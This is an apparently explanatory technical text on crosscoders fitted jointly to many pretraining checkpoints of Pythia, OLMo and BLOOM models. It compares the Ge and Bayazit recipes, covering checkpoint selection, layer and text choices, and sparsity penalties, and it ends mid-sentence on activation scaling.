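# Crosscoders trained jointly on many pretraining checkpoints of one language model

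## What a crosscoder across checkpoints is, and why one dictionary is fitted to all of them

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that researchers fit to several sets of a neural network's activations at once. When those sets come from copies of one language model saved at different points in its training, each dictionary entry keeps the same number in every copy, so a researcher can follow it through the run. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers first used it on training runs in September 2025.

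### Checkpoints, activations and features

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Training changes the model's weights in many small steps, and developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Pythia, a suite of open models used in much of this research, has 154 checkpoints per model, from the untrained network at step 0 to step 143,000. Each checkpoint is a working model that predicts tokens, though early checkpoints do so poorly.

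Each layer of the model adds its output to a vector for each input token. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at a chosen layer is the activation that a crosscoder takes as input. In Pythia-160M, the vector has 768 entries. Two checkpoints have different weights, so they produce different activations for the same token in the same sentence.

Most work in the field assumes that a model represents a concept such as "plural noun" as a direction in its activation space, called a linear feature. The more strongly the concept applies to a token, the further the activation extends in that direction. Single neurons are a poor guide to features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly instead of keeping them at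 right angles. The overlap causes interference, but this stays small as long as only a few features are active on any one token.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that uses this sparsity to pull the features apart again. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it turns an activation $h$ into a code $z$ and the code back into an approximation $\hat h$:

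$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder matrix, $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder matrix, and the $b$ terms are constant offsets. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of the code $z$ to zero and leaves the rest positive. Training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$. Its first term measures the reconstruction error, and its second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises codes that are not sparse. Some designs drop the second term and instead keep a fixed number of the largest entries. The code is much longer than the activation, often with tens of thousands of entries compared with several hundred.

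Each entry of $z$, together with its row in the encoder and its column in the decoder, is a latent. The column is the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. A latent is part of the dictionary, whereas a feature is something the model represents, and the two may not match. For example, if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026, a theory text on deep learning).

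### Why separate autoencoders do not line up

If you fit a separate SAE to each checkpoint, you can't track a latent through training by its number, because the numbering is arbitrary. Shuffling the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder in the same way renumbers the latents without changing the function the SAE computes. Latent 4,000 at one checkpoint therefore has no particular relation to latent 4,000 at the next.

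The arbitrary numbering of latents would matter little if they could be paired afterwards by similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether this works in a case that should be easy. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the same feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then computed the best one-to-one pairing of the latents twice, once from the encoder vectors and once from the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched the same two latents, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

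Only 42% of the latents passed, and only 30% did for SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Adding more seeds increased the share of latents with counterparts only slowly. In a set of nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of the unpaired latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite reliably which texts would activate it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local optima, with the seed determining which one a training run reaches.

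That experiment used the same language model both times. Between two checkpoints the model also changes, so a latent without a counterpart could mean that the model has gained or lost a feature, or only that the second SAE converged to a different optimum. Pairing latents is not enough to determine which happened. Following a latent step by step through 32 checkpoints also requires matching it successfully 31 times.

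How bad the problem is depends on the SAE and the measure. Paulo and Belrose found that an older design, which penalises the sum of the code's entries, agrees better across seeds than the newer TopK design, which keeps only the *k* largest entries. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, nevertheless reached a consistency score of about 0.80 with suitably designed TopK SAEs. Their score averages similarity over paired latents instead of counting the pairs above a threshold, so it does not directly contradict the 42%. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most latents reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Removing even large numbers of the unstable latents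 did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. The unstable latents also spanned much the same subspace in every run, which suggests that each SAE divided the same region differently.

This makes the seed problem less worrying for describing a finished model, but it is less reassuring for studying training. The unstable latents are rarer, active on about 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and a feature that is only beginning to form may well look like them. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned the same latents as another. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the reference but shared only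 2% of its latents under a strict match. At 50 million tokens, the share was 29%.

SAE-Track, from *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), keeps the numbering of latents without fitting all the checkpoints jointly. It starts the SAE for each checkpoint from the finished SAE of the checkpoint before, so latent 4,000 begins each new fit where it ended the last one. The later fits need less than a twentieth of the usual training steps, and the procedure can run alongside pretraining. On Pythia-410M, Xu and colleagues saw some latents keep their meaning, others move to a new one, and others go from noise to a coherent group of tokens.

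Only inheritance links the SAEs in the series. Once a new fit begins, nothing in the loss ties latent 4,000 to its predecessor. If its meaning shifts, the model's representations may have changed, or the SAE may have reused an idle latent. Xu and colleagues ran control experiments and concluded that the general convergence they observed was not an artefact of the method. That is good evidence about the overall trend, but it doesn't show that the history of any single latent is reliable.

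### One shared code, one decoder per checkpoint

A crosscoder needs no pairing step. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in October 2024 in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note they described as preliminary. Their first concern was layers rather than training. A feature that stays in the residual stream for ten layers turns up ten times if each layer has its own SAE. They noted that the duplicates could in theory be grouped afterwards, but that the randomness of SAE training makes this difficult in practice. They instead fitted one dictionary to all layers, so that the grouping happened during training.

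The same construction works for separate models. Lindsey and colleagues fitted a crosscoder with a million latents to the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents fell into three clear groups: a large group shared by both models, and a group of four to five thousand specific to each model. Most of the model-specific latents had no obvious interpretation, which is a reason for caution about latents that appear to be new. Only computing resources limit the number of models, so the method can also be applied to a series of checkpoints.

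For a token such as "dogs" in a sentence, the researcher runs the sentence through every checkpoint and collects the token's activation from each. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix, and the outputs of all the encoders add up to a single set of latent activations, the shared code. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which turns the shared code back into that checkpoint's activation. Training adjusts all these matrices together so that the reconstructions are good at every checkpoint and the code stays sparse.

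Suppose one latent in this dictionary responds to plural nouns. On "dogs" it has a single activation, shared by all checkpoints, but it has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. At a checkpoint where the model does not yet represent plurals, a contribution from this latent would only worsen the reconstruction and add to the penalty, so training shrinks that decoder vector to almost nothing. At later checkpoints the vector is long. A natural way to trace the latent's history is therefore to compare the vector's length, called the decoder norm, across checkpoints.

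The history is in the decoder, not in the code. The crosscoder computes the code for "dogs" from the activations of all the checkpoints, including the final one, so a latent's activity on a token is not evidence that an early checkpoint represented anything similar.

Two groups independently applied this construction to pretraining in September 2025. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted one dictionary to 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, once for Pythia-160M and once for Pythia-6.9B. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) fitted pairs and triplets of checkpoints from models of about a billion parameters in three open families, Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They chose checkpoints at which the model's grammar or activations changed markedly. The first paper appeared at ICLR 2026 and the second at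 ACL 2026.

The choice between 32 checkpoints and three is mostly a tradeoff between resolution and the memory and computation required, which grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. With 32, a latent's decoder norms form a curve that shows whether they rise suddenly or over a long stretch of training. With three, fitting the dictionary takes little enough computation to repeat for several models and random seeds, but the researcher has to know beforehand where in training to look.

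In a crosscoder, a latent counts as the same at two checkpoints because it stands for activity on the same tokens, even if its decoder vectors point in different directions. This is important for pretraining, where Ge and colleagues found that most of the directions in their dictionary turned sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to where they had been. Pairing latents from separate SAEs by cosine similarity would have lost most of them at that point.

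Ge and colleagues argue that the loss discourages the two likely mistakes in matching features across checkpoints. If one latent represented two unrelated features, its activation for one would add noise to the reconstruction of the other. If several latents split one unchanging feature, they would use up room in the dictionary that could have lowered the error elsewhere. The argument is sound, but it describes only a tendency, and Ge and colleagues did find some concepts that moved from one latent to another during training.

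Joint fitting doesn't remove the seed problem. The crosscoder's loss still has many local optima, and a second crosscoder trained with a different seed is likely to divide the same activations somewhat differently. But within one crosscoder, the latents at all checkpoints come from the same solution, so they can be compared across checkpoints. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a joint dictionary for this reason in *Learning to Read Out*, when they moved from activations to a model's output weights. They argue that matching separate SAEs is error-prone because SAEs trained with different seeds disagree.

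### What a user wants to know

Users of such a dictionary usually want to know first when a given latent appears. They can estimate this from the latent's decoder norm at each checkpoint, after choosing a minimum norm for it to count as present. The estimate is only precise to the nearest selected checkpoint.

A latent can be present without helping the model make predictions. Bayazit and colleagues stress that decoder norms compare every latent in the dictionary, whatever the task, which makes it hard to pick out the few that help the model choose "are" over "is". Identifying those latents requires attribution, an estimate of how much the model's output depends on each latent.

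The dictionary can also mislead, because it reproduces the activations only approximately, and possibly less well at some checkpoints than at others. When a latent seems to vanish, a similar latent may now represent its concept. A latent that seems to be new may be separate from others because of the dictionary's size.

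## Choosing the training run, the checkpoints, the layer and the text

A crosscoder can only use checkpoints that a model's developers saved and released. Few open runs include enough checkpoints from the start of training, when the model changes fastest, so the choice of run largely determines which events a study can date. The researcher then chooses which checkpoints to include, which layer to take activations from and which text to run through the model.

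### The open training runs

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built the Pythia models for studies of training (*Pythia*, 2023). They trained eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, every model received the same text in the same order, so a small and a large model at the same step have learned from the same data. They saved each model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps to the end.

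Other researchers have retrained Pythia-160M from different random seeds. Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to two of these runs and saw the same overall pattern in both, so their main result is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But the Pythia models were trained on only about 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the models' modest abilities restrict the tasks they could study.

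OLMo-1B, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), trained on about 3 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Pythia, so it is better suited to studying whether latents survive long training. It is less useful for studying early training, because the first checkpoint after the untrained model that Bayazit and colleagues examined comes at 2 billion tokens, when Pythia-1B has already begun to learn subject–verb agreement.

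Whether the first OLMo or OLMo 2 has better checkpoints depends on the model size. At 1 billion parameters, Bayazit and colleagues preferred the first generation because Ai2 saved checkpoints more often. At 7 billion, He and colleagues preferred OLMo 2, which has public checkpoints at steps 150, 600, 700, 850, 900 and 1,000. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Ai2 also released *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a set of checkpoints from a rerun that started from the original untrained weights. The rerun and the original have steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 in common, but Ai2 warns that performance may differ slightly between them because training is not fully deterministic. A study of early training should probably take all its checkpoints from the rerun, because a difference between the two runs could otherwise look like a change during training.

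BLOOM is multilingual, so researchers can use it to study when languages begin to share latents. However, it has few checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues counted eight per model, compared with 154 for Pythia. The earliest BLOOM-1B checkpoints are at 550 million, 6 billion and 55 billion tokens. None falls between 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, where Pythia-1B does most of its learning of agreement.

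Ge and colleagues rejected both families because BLOOM had too few checkpoints and neither family had early enough ones. To test a second kind of model, they used a GPT-2 run released by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The results were broadly similar, except that latents already present in the untrained model had their largest decoder norms some way into training instead of at the start. Ge and colleagues trace this to GPT-2's position embeddings, vectors that mark where each token stands in the text. Early in training, these vectors are very long and make up most of the activation, so rescaling every checkpoint's activations to the same average length left the other components small at those checkpoints. A model's architecture can therefore change the shape of the norm curves even when the learning is similar.

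Pythia is still needed despite the release of newer open models. He et al. reviewed the alternatives and found that Olmo 3 has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000 of its main training stage. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes at step 5,000, after 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart, or about 94 billion tokens.

### Putting the two Pythia studies on one time axis

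Ge and colleagues identify checkpoints by training step, while Bayazit and colleagues use the number of training tokens. For Pythia, each step is 2,097,152 tokens, because Biderman and colleagues trained every model size with batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The full run of 143,000 steps therefore covers 299.9 billion tokens.

Bayazit and colleagues call the last checkpoint "286B", which is what 143,000 steps come to at a rounded 2 million tokens each. Dividing 286 billion by the exact batch size would wrongly place that checkpoint near step 136,400. With the rounded figure, their labels match the public checkpoints:

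| Label in tokens | Training step | Exact tokens | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128M | 64 | 134 million | 0.04% |
| 1B | 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.36% |
| 4B | 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 1.4% |
| 286B | 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% |

All four checkpoints are among the 32 that Ge and colleagues used, so the two studies can be compared at these points, though on models of different sizes. The conversion from steps to tokens applies only to Pythia. Biderman and colleagues chose a batch four to eight times the usual size for models under a billion parameters, so a step in another family may cover a different number of tokens. Tokens are therefore the safer unit for comparing model families.

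The table also shows that Pythia has few public checkpoints around step 1,000, where Ge and colleagues place the main turning point of training. After step 512, the next checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 2,000. If a latent is absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000, it could have appeared at any of the 488 steps in between, during which the model read about a billion tokens, and using all 154 checkpoints would not narrow this down. He and colleagues note that Pythia's learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, stops rising at step 1,430. A researcher can't tell from the public checkpoints whether a change first visible at step 2,000 came before or after that. Biderman and colleagues released the training code and the order of the data, so a researcher could retrain the model through this period and save checkpoints more often.

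### Sampling the whole run or choosing the jumps

Ge et al. chose their checkpoints by a fixed rule, without looking for particular events. They took all 20 of Pythia's checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 later ones, four between steps 14,000 and 34,000 and eight between 47,000 and 143,000. He et al. list the steps in their schedule, which follows the same pattern. Its later checkpoints are up to 14,000 steps (about 29 billion tokens) apart, although Pythia has one every 1,000 steps. The uncertainty about late events therefore comes from this selection, and a researcher interested in late training could reduce it by including more of the late checkpoints.

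This schedule also affects what the dictionary learns. The crosscoder's loss sums the reconstruction errors from all the checkpoints, and Ge and colleagues scale the activations so that each checkpoint has a similar weight. Twenty of the 32 error terms come from the first 9,000 steps, about 6% of training. This suits a study of how features form, but it gives less weight to distinctions that the model makes only late in training, so the dictionary may devote fewer latents to them.

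Bayazit and colleagues instead looked for points where the model changed, using two measurements. One was accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in a single point of grammar. They kept the subject–verb agreement items and turned each into a choice between two next tokens. After "The octopi", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". Some items have regular or irregular plural subjects, and harder ones put a distracting noun or relative clause between the subject and the verb.

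The other measurement was the cosine similarity between the middle-layer activations of every pair of checkpoints, averaged over the same sentences. It shows how much the activations changed between checkpoints. A block of checkpoints whose activations resemble one another but not those of earlier checkpoints suggests that the model's representations have shifted.

In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance level) at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, and the activations changed markedly over the same period. A smaller jump at 1 billion suggested that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals before it could handle distracting clauses. Bayazit and colleagues therefore chose the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, and the final one.

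For OLMo-1B, they chose checkpoints at 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens. Accuracy was mostly flat after 33 billion, but the activations continued to change, so accuracy alone would have given little reason to study later checkpoints. For BLOOM-1B, they used MultiBLiMP, a multilingual benchmark of the same kind, and chose checkpoints at 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens. At the 6 billion checkpoint, accuracy had jumped on every subtask, though by different amounts in different languages. The previous checkpoint was at 550 million, so the jump could have happened at any point while the training data grew elevenfold.

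Bayazit and colleagues fitted one dictionary to each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and another to the last three, so no single dictionary covers all four checkpoints of a model. For Pythia, the last three checkpoints were at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The same latent number refers to unrelated latents in different dictionaries, so nobody can follow a latent by its number from the earliest checkpoint to the last. The pairwise dictionaries serve as a check on whether the three-checkpoint dictionaries lead to the same general conclusions.

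Choosing checkpoints at the jumps suits the study of a known skill, but a different skill might develop at other times. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of checkpoints can influence their conclusions. In Pythia, the interval from 4 billion tokens to the end covers 98.6% of training, and their dictionaries would miss a latent that formed and faded within it. With 32 checkpoints, a latent would have to form and fade much more quickly to be missed.

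A checkpoint chosen for its jump in accuracy may also come after the activations have changed. Accuracy depends on the model's output weights as well as its hidden states, and He and colleagues found that the output weights lag behind early in training. The similarity measurement avoids this problem because it uses the activations directly, which is a good reason to use both measurements.

Ge and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the number of checkpoints. They removed every other checkpoint from their set of 32 and fitted a dictionary with 24,576 latents to the remaining 16, again on Pythia-160M. The decoder norms followed nearly the same trends, though the timing of changes was less precise. Their evidence is a plot of the norms, which is stronger support for the general pattern than for the history of any one latent.

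The 16 checkpoints were spread over the run in roughly the same way as the original 32, so this tested the effect of using fewer checkpoints, not of covering less of the run. Coverage may matter more. When He and colleagues refitted a dictionary of output weights without the earliest checkpoints, the latents that fade early almost disappeared. Halving the number of checkpoints is therefore a reasonable way to save resources, but a study that starts late in training can't show that early, short-lived latents are rare.

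### The layer

Both groups took activations from the middle of the model. Ge and colleagues used layer 6 of Pythia-160M's 12 layers and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B's 32. Bayazit and colleagues used layer 8 of 16 in Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B and layer 12 of 24 in BLOOM-1B. They chose middle layers because earlier research associates them with more abstract features of language, including features shared between languages. Early layers are more closely tied to the input tokens, and late layers to the choice of the next token.

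Ge and colleagues also fitted a separate crosscoder to each of Pythia-160M's 12 layers, with 24,576 latents each. The crosscoders performed similarly overall but balanced reconstruction accuracy and sparsity differently. Latents in most of the middle layers developed in the same pattern as those in layer 6. In layers 0 and 1, however, most latents already had large decoder norms at initialization.

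This makes sense if latents in the earliest layers mainly identify single tokens, as Ge and colleagues suggest. Even an untrained model assigns each vocabulary token its own random vector, and the first layers mix in little information from the surrounding words. A dictionary can therefore tell tokens apart before the model has learned anything. Someone who studied only layer 0 might wrongly conclude that training creates few new features, because most of the development happens in later layers.

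A middle layer is a good default for studying grammar, but it shows only part of the model. If training moves a feature's computation from layer 5 to layer 9, its latent will fade from a dictionary fitted at layer 6, even though the model still represents the feature. Fitting dictionaries at a few layers would help distinguish a feature that has moved from one the model has lost.

### The text

The text determines which features a crosscoder can find. If it contains no computer code, for example, no latent can form for a feature that only code activates, because the crosscoder never receives those activations. The frequency of each kind of text matters too, since a latent that lowers the error on many tokens reduces the loss more than one that helps on a few.

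Bayazit and colleagues argue for using the model's own training text, on the principle that a system's behaviour reflects the data it learned from. They sampled about 400 million tokens from the Pile for Pythia and the same number from OLMo's training corpus, Dolma. Such a sample contains the topics and languages the model was trained on, in roughly the same proportions.

Bayazit and colleagues could not follow the principle fully for BLOOM, because its training corpus, ROOTS, is spread across many repositories. They substituted mC4, a multilingual collection of web text, and matched the proportions of BLOOM's ten most common languages. English made up 35% of the sample and Hindi 2%, or about 140 million and 8 million tokens. These proportions suit the model, but they gave the crosscoder much less Hindi than English to learn from. If the dictionary has fewer clear latents for Hindi than for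 English, the cause could be the sample as well as the model.

Ge and colleagues used 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, a mixed collection, rather than the Pile, on which Pythia was trained. To test whether the choice mattered, they fitted another crosscoder to the same Pythia-160M checkpoints using FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The decoder norms developed in nearly the same way, which suggests that the overall timing is not specific to one collection. However, the test did not include the Pile, and two dictionaries can show the same overall timing while containing different latents. For a broad picture of when features form, any large and varied English text is probably good enough for Pythia. There is more reason to use the model's own training text when studying particular latents, especially if they concern rare topics or less common languages.

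## Fitting the joint dictionary

Researchers train a crosscoder by gradient descent on activations from the checkpoints. Choosing the sparsity penalty takes the most care, because the penalty also affects the decoder norms that researchers later interpret as a latent's history. Size is also a difficulty, because each additional checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder, and the crosscoder can end up with many times more parameters than the language model.

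### From many activations to one code and back

Ge and colleagues write $a^{\theta}(x)$ for the activation of checkpoint $\theta$ on token $x$, and $\Theta$ for the set of checkpoints. The crosscoder computes

$$z(x)=\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}W_{\text{enc}}^{\theta}\,a^{\theta}(x)+b_{\text{enc}},\qquad f(x)=\sigma(z(x)),\qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}$$

The pre-activation $z$ is the sum of the encoders' outputs plus a bias, and it has one entry per latent. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these entries to zero, which gives the shared code $f$. The reconstruction for checkpoint $\theta$ is $\hat a^{\theta}(x)$. The checkpoints share the encoder bias, but each has its own decoder bias. The decoder bias can represent the part of a checkpoint's activation that is the same on every token, so no latent has to.

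A crosscoder for two checkpoints, one early and one late, might have a latent for plural nouns. On "dogs", the early activation contributes 0.1 to the latent's pre-activation and the late one contributes 2.4. With a bias of −0.5, the total is 2.0, which is the latent's value for both checkpoints. If the latent's decoder norm is 0.05 at the early checkpoint and 1.5 at the late one, the latent adds a vector of length 0.1 to the early reconstruction and one of length 3.0 to the late reconstruction.

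Summing the encoders' outputs is equivalent to concatenating the activations and applying one large encoder. For 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, the concatenated vector has 24,576 entries. A crosscoder is therefore close to an SAE trained on the concatenated vector, except that its penalty treats each checkpoint's decoder separately.

Lindsey and colleagues call this design acausal, because any layer (or here, any checkpoint) can influence the reconstruction of any other. They also tried a version in which each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. Applied to checkpoints, this would stop activations from later checkpoints from influencing the reconstruction of earlier ones. But in their experiments, this version needed a dictionary three to four times larger to match the ordinary crosscoder.

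### Why the penalty includes the decoder norm

Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}\lVert a^{\theta}(x)-\hat a^{\theta}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_{i}\Omega\!\left(f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\theta}\rVert\right)$$

Here $i$ indexes the latents, $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\theta}\rVert$ is the decoder norm of latent $i$ at checkpoint $\theta$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The two published recipes use different functions for $\Omega$. The input to $\Omega$ is the activation times the decoder norm, which is the length of the vector the latent adds to that checkpoint's reconstruction.

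If the penalty used the activation alone, training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser. In the example above, suppose training divides the latent's encoder weights and bias by 100 and multiplies its decoder vectors by 100. The activation falls from 2.0 to 0.02, and the decoder norms rise to 5 and 150. The reconstructions stay the same, but a penalty on the activation alone would fall by 99%. The product of activation and norm does not change, so this rescaling cannot lower a penalty that includes the norm.

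Many SAEs avoid the problem by fixing every decoder vector at length one. That would defeat the purpose of a crosscoder across checkpoints, because the researcher wants to measure the differences in length.

The loss adds up a latent's decoder norms over the checkpoints. Lindsey and colleagues also considered the square root of the sum of the squared norms, which treats all of a latent's decoder vectors as one long vector. They found it gave a better tradeoff between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. They still preferred the plain sum for finding latents specific to one layer or model, and for comparing the loss with that of separate SAEs.

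The plain sum suits the study of training because it pushes small decoder norms towards zero at checkpoints where the latent contributes little. In the example, the early norm of 0.05 adds 0.05 to the plain sum but would raise the square-root version only from 1.5 to about 1.5008, an increase some 60 times smaller. The square-root version would therefore barely affect small norms, making it harder to tell when a latent first appears.

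The plain sum also penalizes one latent present at all 32 checkpoints as much as 32 latents that each cover one checkpoint, provided that their activations and norms match. The penalty therefore does not favor keeping a lasting feature in a single latent. The pressure to do so comes from the limited size of the dictionary.

### ReLU and L1 for pairs and triplets

Bayazit and colleagues used the simpler recipe. Their $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Their $\Omega$ is the identity, which gives an L1 penalty proportional to the length of each latent's contribution.

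Each dictionary has 16,384 latents, a size taken from earlier SAE work on models of similar scale. This gives eight latents per activation dimension for Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, and nearly eleven for BLOOM-1B. Training each crosscoder on 400 million tokens in batches of 4,096 took about 98,000 weight updates. The penalty coefficient rises steadily from zero to 2 over the first 5% of training. This gives latents time to become useful before the penalty reaches full strength, since a latent that the penalty switches off early may never recover.

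They fitted every crosscoder with three random seeds, which shows how much the overall measurements vary between runs. Their text describes the reconstruction error as an average over checkpoints, but their equation uses a sum. For a triplet of checkpoints, the same coefficient of 2 would carry three times as much weight relative to an average as relative to a sum, so it is worth checking the released code before reusing the coefficient.

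An L1 penalty is easy to optimise, but it grows with a latent's contribution, so training can always reduce it a little by making a strong, useful latent slightly weaker. This can distort decoder norms. Ge and colleagues argue that ReLU with L1 also leaves many weak activations that are mostly noise, which makes the code less sparse and harder to interpret.

### JumpReLU and tanh for 32 checkpoints

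Ge and colleagues replaced both parts of the recipe. Their activation function, JumpReLU, sets a value to zero unless it passes a threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This removes weak activations without shrinking strong ones. In their version, the decision also depends on the decoder norm at each checkpoint:

$$f_i^{\theta}(x)=z_i(x)\cdot H\!\left(z_i(x)\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\theta}\rVert-t_i\right)$$

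$H$ is a step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and $t_i$ is a learned threshold that latent $i$ shares across all checkpoints. In the plural-noun example, suppose the threshold is 0.2. At the late checkpoint, the product of pre-activation and norm is 3.0, so the latent is active with its value of 2.0. At the early checkpoint, the product is 0.1, so the latent is off.

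The code can therefore differ slightly between checkpoints. The checkpoints share each latent's pre-activation, so on a given token a latent has the same value at every checkpoint where it is active. But it can be active at some checkpoints and inactive at others, so L0, the average number of active latents per token, can also differ between checkpoints.

This gate is meant to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive at some checkpoints. With a decoder norm of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.2, the plural-noun latent can become active at the early checkpoint if its pre-activation exceeds 4. On those few tokens, the early decoder vector receives a training signal, so it can grow if that improves the reconstruction. On all other tokens, the latent adds nothing to the early reconstruction or to the penalty there.

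Ge and colleagues report that the gate makes the crosscoder perform significantly better. They acknowledge that a latent keeps a small positive norm at checkpoints where it is absent. A researcher dating onsets has to set the minimum norm above this level.

A step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so it provides no gradient for training the thresholds. Ge and colleagues therefore used straight-through estimation, which substitutes an approximate gradient. This can make the thresholds rise too quickly, so the team trained the thresholds at a tenth of the main learning rate for Pythia-160M and three tenths for Pythia-6.9B. All thresholds start at 0.1.

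Their penalty has two parts. For each latent and checkpoint, they first compute an average over the batch $\mathcal{B}$:

$$\omega_i^{\theta}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{B}}\tanh\!\left(f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\theta}\rVert\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}=\lambda\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_i\omega_i^{\theta}\left(1+\frac{\omega_i^{\theta}}{\omega_0}\right)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises steeply near zero and then levels off just below 1. A contribution of length 0.1 adds about 0.1 to the penalty, one of length 3 adds 0.995, and one of length 6 adds barely more. Sparsity means having few active latents, and the penalty comes close to counting them. Shrinking a latent that already contributes strongly therefore hardly lowers the penalty. Under L1, a contribution of length 6 would add twice as much as one of length 3.

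Because tanh gives each clearly active latent a value near 1, $\omega_i^{\theta}$ estimates the share of tokens on which the latent is active. The factor in brackets increases the penalty on latents that are active too often. The penalty per activation is roughly the base rate for latents well below the reference frequency $\omega_0$, double the base rate at $\omega_0$, and eleven times the base rate at $10\omega_0$. Latents active on a large share of tokens are usually hard to interpret, and tanh alone does little to discourage them. Ge and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3, but their hyperparameter table omits $\omega_0$, so a replication has to take it from their code.

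This recipe may make some onsets look sharper than they are. The tanh penalty shrinks small contributions the most and large ones hardly at all, and the gate removes small contributions entirely. Both effects push a latent towards being either clearly present or nearly absent, even if the model develops the feature gradually.

The main settings of the two recipes are:

| | Bayazit and colleagues | Ge and colleagues |
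|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints per dictionary | 2 or 3 | 32 |
| Latents | 16,384 | 6,144 to 98,304 (Pythia-160M); 32,768 (Pythia-6.9B) |
| Training tokens | 400 million | 800 million |
| Tokens per batch | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU with a gate at each checkpoint |
| Sparsity penalty | L1, coefficient 2 | tanh with a frequency term, coefficient 0.3 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00005 (Pythia-160M); 0.00001 (Pythia-6.9B) |
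| Schedule | Penalty rises over the first 5% of training | Learning rate warms up over 10% of training and decays over 20% |

Both groups used the Adam optimiser. Their penalty coefficients are not comparable, because an L1 penalty grows without limit while the tanh of a contribution never exceeds 1. With few checkpoints, the L1 recipe is easier to set up and has fewer settings to tune. The tanh recipe is probably better for tracing the history of latents through their decoder norms, since it shrinks established latents less.

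### Scaling the activations and starting the weights

A language model's activations can be much longer at some checkpoints than at others, and the reconstruction error grows with the square of their length. Suppose the average length is 10 at one checkpoint and 100 at another, and the crosscoder's reconstruction is off by 10% of that length at both. The squared errors are 1 and 100, so training would mostly reduce the error at the second checkpoint.

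Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem across layers by normalising each layer's activations separately, so that every layer counted about equally in the loss. For checkpoints, a researcher can do the same by scaling each one's activations to a common average length:

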